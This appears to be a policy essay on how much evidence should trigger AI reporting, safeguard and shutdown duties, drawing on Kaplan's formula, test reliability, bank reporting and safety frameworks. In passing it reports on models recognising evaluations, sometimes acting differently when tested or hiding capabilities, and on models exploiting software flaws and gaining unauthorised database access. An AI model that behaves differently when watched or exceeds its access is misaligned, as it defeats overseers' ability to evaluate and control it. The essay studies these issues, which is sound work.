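| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | A dangerous model; penalties for near misses | Not specified | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Not specified |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Planned release of an advanced model | Approval needed | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Not specified |
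| California recommendations | Report | "Emergency" | Not specified | The state | Not specified |
| AB 1 | Bill | Critical safety incident | Not specified | Office of Emergency Services | Not specified |
| SB 27 | Bill | Standing limits on research and capabilities | No finding of danger described | The state | Not specified |

### Would Anthropic's draft act too late?

Press coverage of Anthropic's draft focused on its high threshold. TechSpot joked that 49 deaths and $999 million of damage were apparently not a problem. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* questioned whether the power would be enough to keep a model under control, and noted that the Commerce Department would effectively be the only agency able to stop one.

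The figures describe the harm that a model threatens to cause, so the government would not have to wait for 50 people to die before acting. No one could predict an attack precisely enough to distinguish 49 deaths from 51. The threshold mainly excludes smaller dangers that other laws may be better suited to address, such as a model that helps thousands of criminals commit minor fraud.

Critics have a stronger argument about the timetable. The 72 hours start when the evaluator completes the assessment, so if an evaluator sees an alarming result in the first week of a six-week assessment, the draft as reported would not require a warning until the seventh week. The Commerce Department would then need time to prepare its case. Periodic assessments could also miss what a model does between them, and a power to block releases would not have stopped the unreleased model that attacked Hugging Face.

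Anthropic called the draft's provisions "sensible policies" and said it had promoted the same ideas to federal and state lawmakers since June. There are good reasons to require strong evidence before a shutdown. An official who could stop a model on suspicion might use the power to punish a company for its politics or to help a rival, and involving a judge would make that harder. Customers could also lose a service they need because of a test result that later proves wrong. The 90-day transition for phenformin patients suggests that these harms may be serious in a long shutdown.

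Involving a judge need not cause much delay. Under the ordinary federal rules, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing from the other side if waiting would cause irreparable harm. An order issued that way normally lasts up to 14 days and can be extended once for the same period. The government could use that time to test the model further while the developer prepared its defence. Anthropic's draft could allow such an order on weaker evidence than a lasting ban requires, and require evaluators to report alarming results immediately.

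## How the costs of error set the standard

A two-week restraining order can rest on weaker evidence than a permanent ban because it does less damage if it turns out to be mistaken. In 1968 the law professor John Kaplan expressed this idea as a formula. Lawmakers can use it to work out how probable a danger must be before a developer has to report a model, add safeguards or shut it down.

### Kaplan's formula

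Kaplan assumed that a jury should choose the verdict with the lower expected loss. Ligertwood (1976), in *The Uncertainty of Proof*, works through the algebra for a criminal trial, and the same algebra applies to an AI duty. Let F be the loss from a false alarm, M the loss from a miss, and p the probability that the model is dangerous.

- Imposing the duty is a mistake only if the model is safe, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × F.
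- Not imposing it is a mistake only if the model is dangerous, so the expected loss is p × M.

The duty is worth imposing when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which simplifies to:

p > F / (F + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, as in an ordinary civil case. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. That is close to the average that federal judges gave McCauliff for proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

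The standard of proof depends only on the ratio between the costs of the two kinds of error. Kaplow (2012) points out in *Burden of Proof* that high stakes alone are therefore no reason to demand stronger proof, because they often make both errors worse.

### Three duties, three thresholds

The figures below are invented, but they show how far the threshold can move from one duty to another.

| Duty | Cost of a false alarm (F) | Cost of a miss (M) | Threshold |
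|---|---|---|---|
| Report the model | $0.2 million | $100 million | 0.2% |
| Add safeguards | $50 million | $1 billion | 4.8% |
| Shut the model down | $2 billion | $10 billion | 16.7% |

On these figures, a developer whose model has a 10% chance of being dangerous should report it and add safeguards, but may keep it running. All three thresholds are far below 50%. A law that required safeguards only when danger was more likely than not would treat spending $50 million on needless safeguards as equally bad as losing $1 billion because needed ones were missing.

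M is the loss that the duty would avert, which is usually much less than the whole harm. Suppose a dangerous model would do $12 billion of damage on average. A shutdown would avert all of it but cost $2 billion, so the net loss from failing to shut the model down is $10 billion. Safeguards stop only some attacks, so they avert only part of the damage. A report averts damage only if officials act on it, so even an M of $100 million, less than 1% of the damage, may be too high. A drafter who used the full $12 billion for every duty would require safeguards at a 0.4% chance of danger, less than a tenth of the correct threshold.

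Competition also affects M. If attackers could switch to an equally capable rival model, shutting down the first might avert only $2.5 billion of damage. After the $2 billion cost of the shutdown, M would be $0.5 billion and the threshold would rise to 80%. This is the lead manufacturers' argument from *Ethyl* in economic form. Considering the two models together answers it, because stopping both would cost $4 billion and avert the full $12 billion, which gives a threshold of 33%.

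### How many tests should flag a model?

The formula gives a threshold, but regulators also need evidence that a particular model is above it. Suppose there are 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous, and a test that flags 90% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones. Regulators can run several such tests. Assume for now that the tests' errors are independent, so a safe model that one test wrongly flags is no more likely than any other safe model to be flagged by the next. The table shows what happens if a duty applies only when every test flags the model.

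| Tests, all of which must flag the model | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | False alarms | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 27 | 25% |
| 2 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 8.1 | 50% |
| 3 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 75% |
| 4 | 6.6 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 90% |
| 5 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 0.2 | 96% |

The odds that a model is dangerous start at one to nine. A flag is three times as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one, so each flag triples the odds.

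Two flags put the probability that a model is dangerous at exactly 50%, which is not "more likely than not", so a regulator with the burden of proof would need a third. Requiring the third flag prevents 5.7 false alarms but lets 0.8 more dangerous models through. This is worthwhile for a shutdown, since it saves about $11 billion in needless shutdowns and adds $8 billion in losses from missed models. It is not worthwhile for safeguards, because it saves less than $0.3 billion and adds $0.8 billion in losses.

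Requiring every test to flag the model is also wasteful. If regulators run four tests and order a shutdown when at least three flag the model, they catch 9.5 dangerous models with 7.5 false alarms. Errors then cost about $20 billion in total, compared with $36 billion if all four tests must flag it.

Passing a test is also evidence, but a model that passes one still has a 1.6% chance of being dangerous. A model that passes two has a 0.23% chance, which is just above the reporting threshold, so it would need to pass a third to fall below it. For a duty as light as reporting, wording close to "unless danger can be ruled out" is reasonable, but the same wording would impose a very heavy burden if it triggered a shutdown.

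All these probabilities depend on the share of models that are dangerous. If only one in 100 were dangerous, three flags would give a probability of 21%, not 75%. Kaplow argues that decisions about future conduct require these base rates, just as a doctor reading a test result needs to know how common the disease is. Lawyers are often uneasy about using them.

### Why real tests are weaker evidence

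Real tests are unlikely to make independent errors. Many tests for biological danger reward textbook knowledge, so a safe model that knows the textbooks may fail all of them. Suppose 18 of the 90 safe models are like this, and the other 72 each have a 12.5% chance of failing any one test. Each test still flags 30% of safe models, as before. But requiring three flags now produces about 18 false alarms instead of 2.4, and the chance that a flagged model is dangerous is 29% instead of 75%. Requiring five flags lowers that chance to 25%, because the two extra tests clear some dangerous models but almost none of the safe ones still flagged.

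Several tests can miss a dangerous model for the same reason. If each test has a one-in-ten chance of missing the model and the errors are independent, the model has a one-in-1,000 chance of passing three tests. If the same weakness causes every miss, the chance stays at one in ten however many tests the developer runs.

One possible common cause is that models can recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the models would rank the test transcript as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of the three closed-source developers did better than its predecessors, and the models recognised many kinds of test. The study asked the models directly, so its results show that they can recognise tests, but not how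 often they think about it unprompted.

Tests can also understate a model's abilities when testers do too little to draw them out. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes the "evals gap", a term from the testing organisation Apollo Research for cases where models fail a task without tools but often succeed when testers give them a better set-up. For this reason, *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) treats capability tests as lower bounds on what a model can do.

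If poor elicitation reduced the share of dangerous models that each test catches from 90% to 60%, and false alarms stayed the same, a model with three flags would have only a 47% chance of being dangerous. A model that passed one test would have a 6% chance of being dangerous, instead of 1.6%. Because 6% is above the 4.8% threshold, that model would still need safeguards.

The evidence is more mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert misbehaviour, and adding reasoning about being tested reduced it. In *SayDo* (2026), which tested models that controlled simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. But *SayDo*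 found no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" response to a simulated test, but concluded that the test probably required it to do the task, and did it.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Declining was sensible for an evaluator, but under a law, whether the release went ahead would then depend on who bore the burden of proof.

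Tests can also overstate the danger. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it detects that its actions have no consequences. So regulators cannot correct for models recognizing tests just by assuming that every result understates the danger. That assumption is more reasonable for capabilities, which a model can hide more easily than fake.

### When nobody knows the probability

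Kaplan's formula needs a probability, and for many AI dangers there is little data to estimate one. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn that a single score can hide uncertainty and look more precise than it is. They also consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions under great uncertainty, partly because it deals poorly with harms that nobody can quantify.

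These are good reasons not to trust an estimate of exactly 12%, but the formula often works with a range. If experts' estimates run from 6% to 14%, the three thresholds above still give one answer, which is to report the model, add safeguards and leave it running. If the estimates run from 6% to 40%, only the shutdown is in dispute, so researchers can focus on that.

For the disputed duty, Ziosi and colleagues describe a method from climate planning called robust decision making, which tests each option against many plausible futures. A simple version compares the two ends of the range:

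| Probability of danger | Expected loss from a shutdown | Expected loss from no shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | $1.9 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 40% | $1.2 billion | $4 billion |

An official who wanted to avoid the worst result would order the shutdown, because its expected loss never exceeds $1.9 billion. But this approach gives the highest estimate so much influence that a single alarmist expert could decide the matter. Ziosi and colleagues say that such methods remain largely untested for frontier AI.

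### When the loss has no limit

As M, the cost of a miss, grows, the threshold falls towards zero. If a miss would cost $10 trillion, the $2 billion shutdown is justified at a probability of 0.02%. If the loss is infinite, as some people consider human extinction to be, any nonzero probability justifies the shutdown, and the formula becomes an absolute rule.

If extinction counts as an infinite loss, the standard gives no useful guidance, because hardly any model has a zero chance of contributing to a catastrophe. A ban might also slightly increase the chance of extinction, for instance by giving an advantage to a less careful developer, so the losses from a mistaken ban (F) and from a missed danger (M) could both be infinite. Evaluations also have limited accuracy. If evaluators wrongly clear one in every 100 dangerous models they assess, their approval cannot show that a model's risk is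 below 0.02% unless dangerous models are already rare.

The forum post *Upper bounds on tolerable risk* nevertheless makes a fair comparison. Engineers regarded a one-in-16 annual chance that New York's Citicorp Center would collapse as unacceptable, yet many people seem comfortable with higher chances of human extinction from AI. The post argues that "abundant caution" matters more than perfectly calibrated estimates, and that no other looming threat to humanity would justify the gamble. If that is right, the benefits of going ahead cannot bring F close to M, and legislators should accept many false alarms to avoid one miss of this kind. They still need a finite limit if they want to permit any frontier model.

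### Waiting for more evidence

Kaplan's jury has to reach a verdict at the end of the trial, but a regulator can often order another test. Suppose one test has flagged a model, which puts the chance of danger at 25%. This is above the 16.7% threshold for a shutdown, so a regulator who had to decide immediately should shut the model down. The expected loss from doing so is $1.5 billion, because there is a 75% chance that the model is safe and the shutdown wastes $2 billion.

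Now suppose the regulator runs a second, independent test first. The test has a 45% chance of flagging the model, which would raise the probability of danger to 50% and justify a shutdown with an expected loss of $1 billion. The model has a 55% chance of passing, which would reduce the probability to 4.5%. The regulator would then leave it running, with an expected loss of about $0.45 billion. The average expected loss, weighted by the chance of each result, is $0.7 billion, so waiting for the second test is worth $0.8 billion.

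That calculation assumes nothing goes wrong during the test. On these figures, waiting is no longer worthwhile if a dangerous model has more than about a one-in-three chance of doing its damage before the result arrives. Temporary safeguards can reduce that chance, which is another reason to set a lower threshold for them than for a shutdown.

Waiting is most valuable before an irreversible step. A developer that delays publishing a model's weights by a month loses a month of benefits, but one that publishes before the next test cannot withdraw them if that test goes badly. The same uncertainty can therefore justify delaying publication while keeping a model in use on the developer's own servers with close monitoring.

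### Effects on conduct

Kaplow's more fundamental objection is that the usual standards of proof don't account for how the standard itself influences people's behaviour. A court that asks whether a defendant probably did something harmful takes the defendant's behaviour as given. But requiring less proof for liability deters more harmful acts, and it also discourages harmless acts by people who fear being wrongly held liable. Kaplow argues that legislators should set the standard by weighing these two effects, and that the required probability may be far above or below 50%.

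Counting correct and mistaken decisions can therefore be misleading. Suppose the threat of a shutdown deters developers from building five of the ten dangerous models in the earlier example and 30 of the 90 safe ones. One test now flags 4.5 dangerous models and 18 safe ones. Only 20% of flagged models are dangerous, down from 25%, so the rule looks less accurate even though it has halved the number of dangerous models. Whether the rule is good depends largely on the value of the 30 safe models that were never built, which the test results cannot show.

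A stricter standard can even increase the number of mistaken findings. If it weakens deterrence, more harmful acts occur, so officials open more investigations and blame the wrong party in some of them.

Kaplow makes an exception for decisions about future conduct, such as licensing a driver or approving a drug. The right standard there is close to Kaplan's, because the authority is choosing whether to allow an activity and can weigh its likely harms and benefits. An examiner should be more certain that a driver is safe before licensing them to carry hazardous substances than before granting an ordinary licence. Deciding whether a developer may release a model is much the same.

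A fine for failing to report an incident cannot undo the failure, so it matters mainly through its effect on developers' future behaviour. If a regulator could win such cases on weak evidence, developers might report more incidents, but they might also run fewer tests and keep fewer records to limit the evidence against them. A law could reduce this problem by setting a low threshold for the duty to report but requiring proof to the ordinary civil standard before a regulator can impose a fine.

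Many decisions have both effects. A shutdown order, for example, stops one model and influences what other companies build. For such decisions, Kaplow would set the standard by adding up the costs and benefits of each effect. Kaplow also mentions the danger that governments will use weak standards against political opponents. That danger is a reason to require more evidence for a shutdown than the formula alone would.

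Kaplow concedes that this approach needs field-specific evidence that is not readily available. Nobody yet knows how many developers would avoid a test because of what it might trigger. Kaplan's formula is a good starting point for safeguards and releases, which concern future conduct, but a much less reliable guide to penalties.

### Who should do the calculation

Kaplan's formula can produce unjust results if a court applies it to one person at a time. Ligertwood imagines an unemployed man with a bad record on trial for one of a spate of burglaries. A jury might convict him on slight evidence, which the law does not permit, because it decides that acquitting him if he were guilty would be a disaster and convicting him if he were innocent would matter little.

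Australian civil courts let only some of the consequences of a finding affect how readily they make it. Ligertwood notes that a judge in a car accident case is supposed to ignore whether the driver has insurance, even though insurance largely determines who pays.

A regulator who calculated F separately for each developer might similarly demand more proof against a rich company than a poor one, only because a shutdown would cost the rich one more. Legislators would do better to estimate the costs once for each duty and write the resulting threshold into the law. Tribe opposed using mathematical methods to design trial procedures as well as to decide cases, because he thought they conflicted with other important values. That objection has less force for AI duties, which mostly regulate products.

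MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13*, teaching notes on Kaplan's article, raises another objection. A jury that thinks guilt is 60% likely cannot find the defendant 60% guilty. AI law largely avoids this problem because it can impose a lighter duty when the evidence is weaker.

### Explicit limits on risk

Some proposals set a limit on risk directly, without comparing the costs of error. Koessler and colleagues suggest, for example, that a model be allowed to raise the likelihood of a given amount of cybercrime damage by no more than a set number of percentage points. A developer would then trace the steps from capability to harm, find the capability at which the risk exceeds the limit, and use that as its capability threshold.

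A capability large enough to breach a risk limit may still be too small to measure. Suppose a limit allows a model to add 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance of a successful biological attack. If five groups attempt one each year and each has a 1% chance of success, the model would reach the limit by raising each group's chance by only about 0.02 percentage points. No uplift trial of a realistic size could detect that, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on expert judgement. Koessler and colleagues also worry that developers would have an incentive to produce artificially low estimates.

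Caputo and colleagues propose tiers that combine probability with severity. In their example, a minor harm might be acceptable at a probability of 85% but not 95%, and a serious one at 1% but not 5%. They would define the tiers with figures where the data allow, with scenarios where they don't, and with capabilities as a last resort. They think cybersecurity is a good place to start, because minor attacks will probably come before major ones and existing reporting systems will record many of them.

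A fixed limit on its own can lead to poor decisions. If a 1% chance of a $10 billion loss is acceptable, a developer with a 0.5% chance doesn't have to do anything, even if $1 million of safeguards would remove an expected loss of $50 million. Other industries deal with this by requiring companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". In the UK nuclear industry, a plant's annual risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those limits, the operator has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

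| Approach | What decides whether to act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's formula | Whether the expected benefit of the duty exceeds its cost | Needs estimates of both costs and a probability |
| Koessler and colleagues | A limit on added risk, which helps set capability thresholds | The permitted increase may be too small to measure |
| Caputo and colleagues | Tiers of probability and severity | Someone must decide where each tier begins |
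| UK nuclear limits | An upper limit, a lower limit, and reasonable reductions in between | Depends on good failure data |

The nuclear model looks the most promising for AI. Its upper limit rules out some risks whatever the benefits, which addresses the problem of unlimited losses. Below that limit, a comparison of costs like Kaplan's can settle most cases. But at an expert meeting that the OECD described after the 2025 AI Action Summit, some participants warned that AI systems change constantly, have many uses and have little history of accidents. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it.

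Companies have mostly not stated such limits themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored OpenAI's framework 0% on whether it expressed its risk tolerance fully in numbers. The framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not state what probability of such harm OpenAI would accept. According to the European think tank CFG, government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals.

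A public body is preferable partly because risks accumulate across companies. If 20 developers each kept the annual chance of causing a catastrophe to one in 10,000, the chance of at least one catastrophe over 50 years would be almost 10%. No single company can set a limit for that total. Ziosi and colleagues describe how the total can rise unnoticed when each developer compares its new model only with the models already on the market.

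## Over- and under-enforcement in practice

Kaplow's warning that a standard of proof changes how people behave applies to reporting duties as well as penalties. US banks offer a long record of this. Since 1996, they have had to report suspicious transactions on evidence well short of proof, and the government publishes the number of reports every year.

### Low triggers and defensive reporting

The legal test is in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*. A bank must file a suspicious activity report on a transaction of at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" one of the following:

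- the money comes from crime, or the customer wants to hide that it does
- the customer is trying to evade the reporting rules
- the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or is unusual for that customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation.

"Reason to suspect" also covers a bank whose staff suspected nothing but should have. The bank normally has 30 days to file.

Banks risk very little by reporting too much but can be fined heavily for reporting too little. The regulation protects them from liability for the reports they file, and Greg Baer told senators in 2018 that regulators had apparently never punished a bank for a needless one (*Testimony of Greg Baer*). *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) lists fines of $24 million to $50 million for banks that failed to file.

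William J. Fox ran FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions. In *Remarks of William J. Fox* (2004), he described "defensive filing", in which banks reported transactions that were not really suspicious, often on their lawyers' advice. Some examiners reportedly judged a bank by comparing its number of reports with those of other banks its size. Fox thought the banks' caution was justified, but warned that needless reports made the rest less valuable and put innocent customers' affairs into a government computer.

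FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, about 13,000 a day, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. Banks, savings associations and credit unions filed about 2.2 million in the 2025 calendar year, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026).

It is harder to establish how many of these reports help anyone. A widely quoted figure comes from *Getting to Effectiveness*, by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry lobby. The 19 banks that supplied data reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports. Among the banks that tracked follow-up inquiries from law enforcement, a median of 4% of reports led to one.

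That probably understates their use, because investigators can search the reports without contacting the bank. FinCEN counted almost 64 million searches of its data in fiscal 2025. About one in ten of the criminal investigations that the tax authorities opened that year began with a suspicious activity report, but this doesn't measure the share of reports that contribute to a case. The five FBI programmes in the review found their subjects in about 20,000 of the year's suspicious activity reports, or 0.4% of the total. Other agencies use the reports too, and some reports may become useful years later, so the true share is presumably higher.

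By Kaplan's formula, a success rate of 4% could still justify filing if missing a real case does more than 24 times as much harm as a needless report. But 4% is an average, and defensive filing adds reports that are much less likely to help.

Officials now agree that banks file too many suspicious activity reports. Hurley (2025), in *Remarks by Under Secretary for Terrorism and Financial Intelligence John K. Hurley*, blamed regulatory pressure for a growing number of "not so useful" reports. FinCEN has since told banks they need not manually review a customer's account after each report to see whether the suspicious activity continued, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*. In April, FinCEN (2026) also proposed letting banks concentrate on higher-risk activity. The overhaul was still a proposal in October, when Haque (2026), in *Banks want AML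 data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*, described a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker.

Simply raising the trigger can mean losing useful information. GAO reports that doubling the $5,000 threshold would have cut banks' suspicious activity reports by 21% in 2018, and that law enforcement agencies feared losing intelligence as a result.

### How too many reports hide the important ones

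Takáts models a bank that knows more than it can put in a short report. The bank's monitoring gives it a signal of how suspicious a transaction is, but the government sees only whether the bank filed a report. If the government proves that an unreported transaction was money laundering, it fines the bank. It never fines the bank for reporting a lawful transaction.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 transactions are money laundering, the bank's signal is right 90% of the time, and the government can investigate 50 reports.

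| What the bank reports | Reports | Money laundering among them | Cases the government can expect to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions with a suspicious signal | 108 | 9 (8.3%) | About 4 |
| Every transaction | 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 0.5 |

The second policy misses nothing on paper, but the government finds far fewer criminals because the reports no longer tell it where to look.

Large fines push a bank towards reporting every transaction. Say a report costs $100 to prepare, and the government would uncover one in ten unreported cases of money laundering. If the fine is above $12,000, the bank saves money by reporting suspicious transactions. Above about $892,000, it also saves money by reporting those that look innocent, since each still has a one-in-892 chance of being money laundering.

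Takáts therefore recommends lower fines, and perhaps a fee for each report so that banks pay something for making other reports less useful. The model also implies that fines should fall as money laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate a more harmful crime harder, which already makes it riskier for a bank not to report.

Takáts found the US record consistent with the model, because fines and reports had risen while money-laundering prosecutions had fallen. Evidence from Italy is more favourable to enforcement. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, found that banks filed more reports after inspections, and not only low-quality ones. Both findings can be right, because in the model pressure does harm only once it is excessive.

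AI regulators should be less vulnerable to this problem for now, because an office that receives a few dozen incident reports a year can read them all, and developers can attach their evidence. Dilution would become a danger if minor failures by AI agents had to be reported to an office as small as the European unit of 36 people.

### High triggers reward not knowing

Under-enforcement arises when a duty depends on proof and the developer controls the evidence. Suppose the developer with forty volunteers is considering a larger trial. The law requires $50 million of safeguards once a developer establishes that its model can guide a novice, and staff think there is a 30% chance that the trial would establish this. Running the trial would therefore add an expected $15 million in safeguards to the cost of the trial itself, and the developer can avoid the duty by not running it.

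The developer may still test because it fears lawsuits or a damaged reputation. But it could also run a trial too small to prove anything, or delete its agents' activity logs after a week so that nobody can find an incident in them.

Polinsky and Shavell analysed how disclosure duties affect companies' incentive to look for risks in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). A duty to disclose known risks gives customers more of the information that companies already have. But it can discourage companies from looking for risks, because they can no longer keep bad news to themselves. In their model, mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect if companies must pay for all the harm their products cause, however careful they were.

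Direct evidence of avoided tests is scarce because a test that nobody ran leaves no record, but withheld results are easier to find. In 1991 the EPA offered to cap penalties for chemical companies that handed over overdue information on substantial risks, and the companies submitted more than 10,000 studies. The legal trigger for reporting was already fairly low, so its wording alone had not been enough to make them report.

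US product-safety law uses a similar trigger but makes ignorance a weaker excuse. A company must immediately tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission when it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product has a defect which could create a substantial hazard. The company does not have to establish that the defect exists, and its report need not admit one. The Commission's rules allow 24 hours to report and, if the company is unsure, normally no more than ten working days to investigate. They also treat a company as knowing what it would have learned by analysing complaints, injury reports and its own engineers' findings with due care.

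In 2023 the exercise company Peloton agreed to pay $19 million, partly for reporting a treadmill hazard too late. By the time it told the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, it had more than 150 reports of the machine pulling people, pets or objects underneath, including one in which a child died. Under a rule that required proof of a defect, Peloton could have argued that it was still investigating.

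For AI, this wording would cover a developer that ignored its volunteers' transcripts but not one that never recruited volunteers, so it needs to be paired with a separate duty to test. The EU's Code of Practice and SB 53 both cover risk assessment but leave much of the choice of tests to the developer, which can pick tests that are unlikely to find anything.

### Triggers that companies can move

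A developer that writes its own trigger can also change it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by researchers at SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it makes decisions. A firm promise scored higher than a phrase such as "may consider". One researcher gave the initial score on each criterion, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

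Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could improve a lot by adopting practices already in use.

SaferAI's scores measure written promises, which a company may exceed or break. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had promised to share evaluation results. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which ranked third.

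Two companies revised their frameworks during the assessment, and both weakened some commitments without a clear justification.

| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| xAI (February and August 2025) | Outside experts will test the safeguards | Outside experts "may" receive unredacted versions of publications |
| xAI | Notify law enforcement "immediately" | "We may notify" law enforcement |
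| Google DeepMind (versions 2.0 and 3.0) | AI research speeds up substantially, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate | AI research speeds up substantially from "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | The safety case "will be updated" | The safety case "may be updated if deemed necessary" |

An outsider could check whether research had doubled in speed, but would struggle to show that a model had passed the later threshold. Changing "will" to "may" makes the promised action optional, so failing to take it would no longer be a breach.

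xAI's February draft also contained capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and the final framework in August no longer included them. That sequence does not prove a motive, and the company may have had technical reasons. But a law that relied on the framework would have lost its trigger just after a model reached it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* contrasts these revisions with Anthropic's new policy of February 2026, which came with extensive public reasoning. SB 53 now similarly requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Yet the law's penalties for breaking a framework also give companies a reason to promise less. xAI and Google made the changes in the table before SB 53 became law, so later revisions will be better evidence of whether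 the penalties have that effect.

### Vague wording in court

Companies can also challenge a trigger that the legislature wrote. The US Constitution forbids laws so vague that people must guess what they prohibit or officials can enforce them arbitrarily. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down a clause in a federal statute for this reason. The clause lengthened prison sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another", wording that resembles many AI triggers.

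The justices objected to two problems in combination. Judges had to estimate the risk from an imagined typical version of the crime rather than from what the defendant had done, and the statute did not make clear how much risk was enough. They said they did not doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct.

SB 53's "foreseeable and material risk" standard would probably survive such a vagueness challenge. The standard applies to a particular model, and in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) the US Supreme Court allowed more vagueness in economic regulation and in laws with civil penalties, because businesses can study the rules and ask officials what they mean. A developer's best argument would be that it has to imagine a typical attacker, as the judges had to imagine a typical crime.

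Most disputes will probably be about what valid wording means. For forty years, US federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now reach their own reading, though an agency's view may persuade them.

Courts still give agencies more latitude on facts than on what a statute means. If the SAFE AI Act passes and the Commerce Secretary interprets "serious and immediate danger" to include a 5% chance of catastrophe within a year, a court would decide for itself whether the phrase extends that far. It would defer more to the Secretary's finding that a particular model poses a 5% risk. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by writing in a number or expressly authorizing the Secretary to define the term. State courts follow their own rules, and California's already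 gave an agency's reading of a statute only as much weight as the circumstances warranted.

Vague triggers have some advantages over fixed numbers. Takáts explains that lawmakers left "suspicious" undefined so that criminals could not plan around it. Banks must also report any cash transaction above $10,000, and criminals avoid this fixed trigger by splitting their deposits. Fixed numbers also go out of date. GAO notes that the Treasury set the $10,000 figure in 1972, equivalent to about $72,880 in 2023. An inflation-adjusted threshold would have cut the number of cash reports by at least 90% in each year since 2014. Compute thresholds share both weaknesses, since developers can plan training runs just below them and better algorithms change what they capture.

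### The debate on evidence

Researchers also disagree about how much evidence governments should have before they regulate AI at all. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demands for strong evidence can be used to delay regulation, as tobacco and fossil-fuel companies did for decades. The evidence on AI is also skewed, because companies hold much of it and choose what to release, and because familiar, measurable harms are easier to document than new ones. The paper recommends that the first rules require developers and governments to look for evidence, and it lists 15 ways to do so.

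Bommasani and colleagues defend evidence-based policy in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025). They want governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure of safety practices, monitor harms afterwards and protect outside researchers, rather than wait for evidence to appear.

Narayanan, who co-wrote that article, is more sceptical of forecasts. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can estimate the chance of human extinction from AI the way insurers estimate the chance of a car accident, because there are no comparable past events to count and no established theory to calculate from. In one forecasting tournament, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among experienced forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments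 should not impose costly restrictions based on such numbers, partly because a government owes the people it restricts a justification that does not depend on a contested guess.

This objection is strong against a shutdown order based only on a forecast of extinction, but weaker for dangers that testers can measure or that have started to occur. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026) points out that models have now exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, which were hypothetical risks until recently. Refusing to act because a probability is uncertain leaves the public exposed to the risk.

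The people in this debate disagree less about duties that impose little burden. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves consider reducing uncertainty an important policy aim and favour monitoring AI failures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Bommasani helped to write, calls for "evidence-generating policy", including public disclosure, outside evaluations, whistleblower protection and reports of harm. It counts simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence, so legislators would not have to wait for observed harm.

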